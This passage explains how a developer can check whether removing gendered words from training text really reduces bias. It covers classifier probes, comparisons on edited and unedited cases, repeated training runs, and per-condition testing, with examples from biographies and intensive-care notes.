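A developer can start by training a classifier to predict gender from the edited text. As the patient records showed, one pass through the data is not enough, so training should continue until the score stops rising. The developer should then compare that score with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. The classifier test is misleading for swapped data, because each text is identical to its copy once the gendered words are gone. The classifier can then only guess, even if "children" still distinguishes real women from real men.

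The developer should next measure gaps between women and men on real, unedited cases, because the system will receive those in use. If the system will edit every input first, the developer should test both edited and unedited cases, to see what happens when someone skips the edit. The developer should also compare the model with one trained in the same way on unedited data, and train each model several times. Jourdan and colleagues trained 50 models on different samples of 10,000 biographies. Most favoured male surgeons, but some favoured female ones, partly because each test set contained only about 41 people whom the model labelled as surgeons.

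Finally, the developer should test the original task separately for each occupation or medical condition. An average over the ten conditions in the intensive-care notes would have hidden that the model could no longer recognise urinary tract infections at all.
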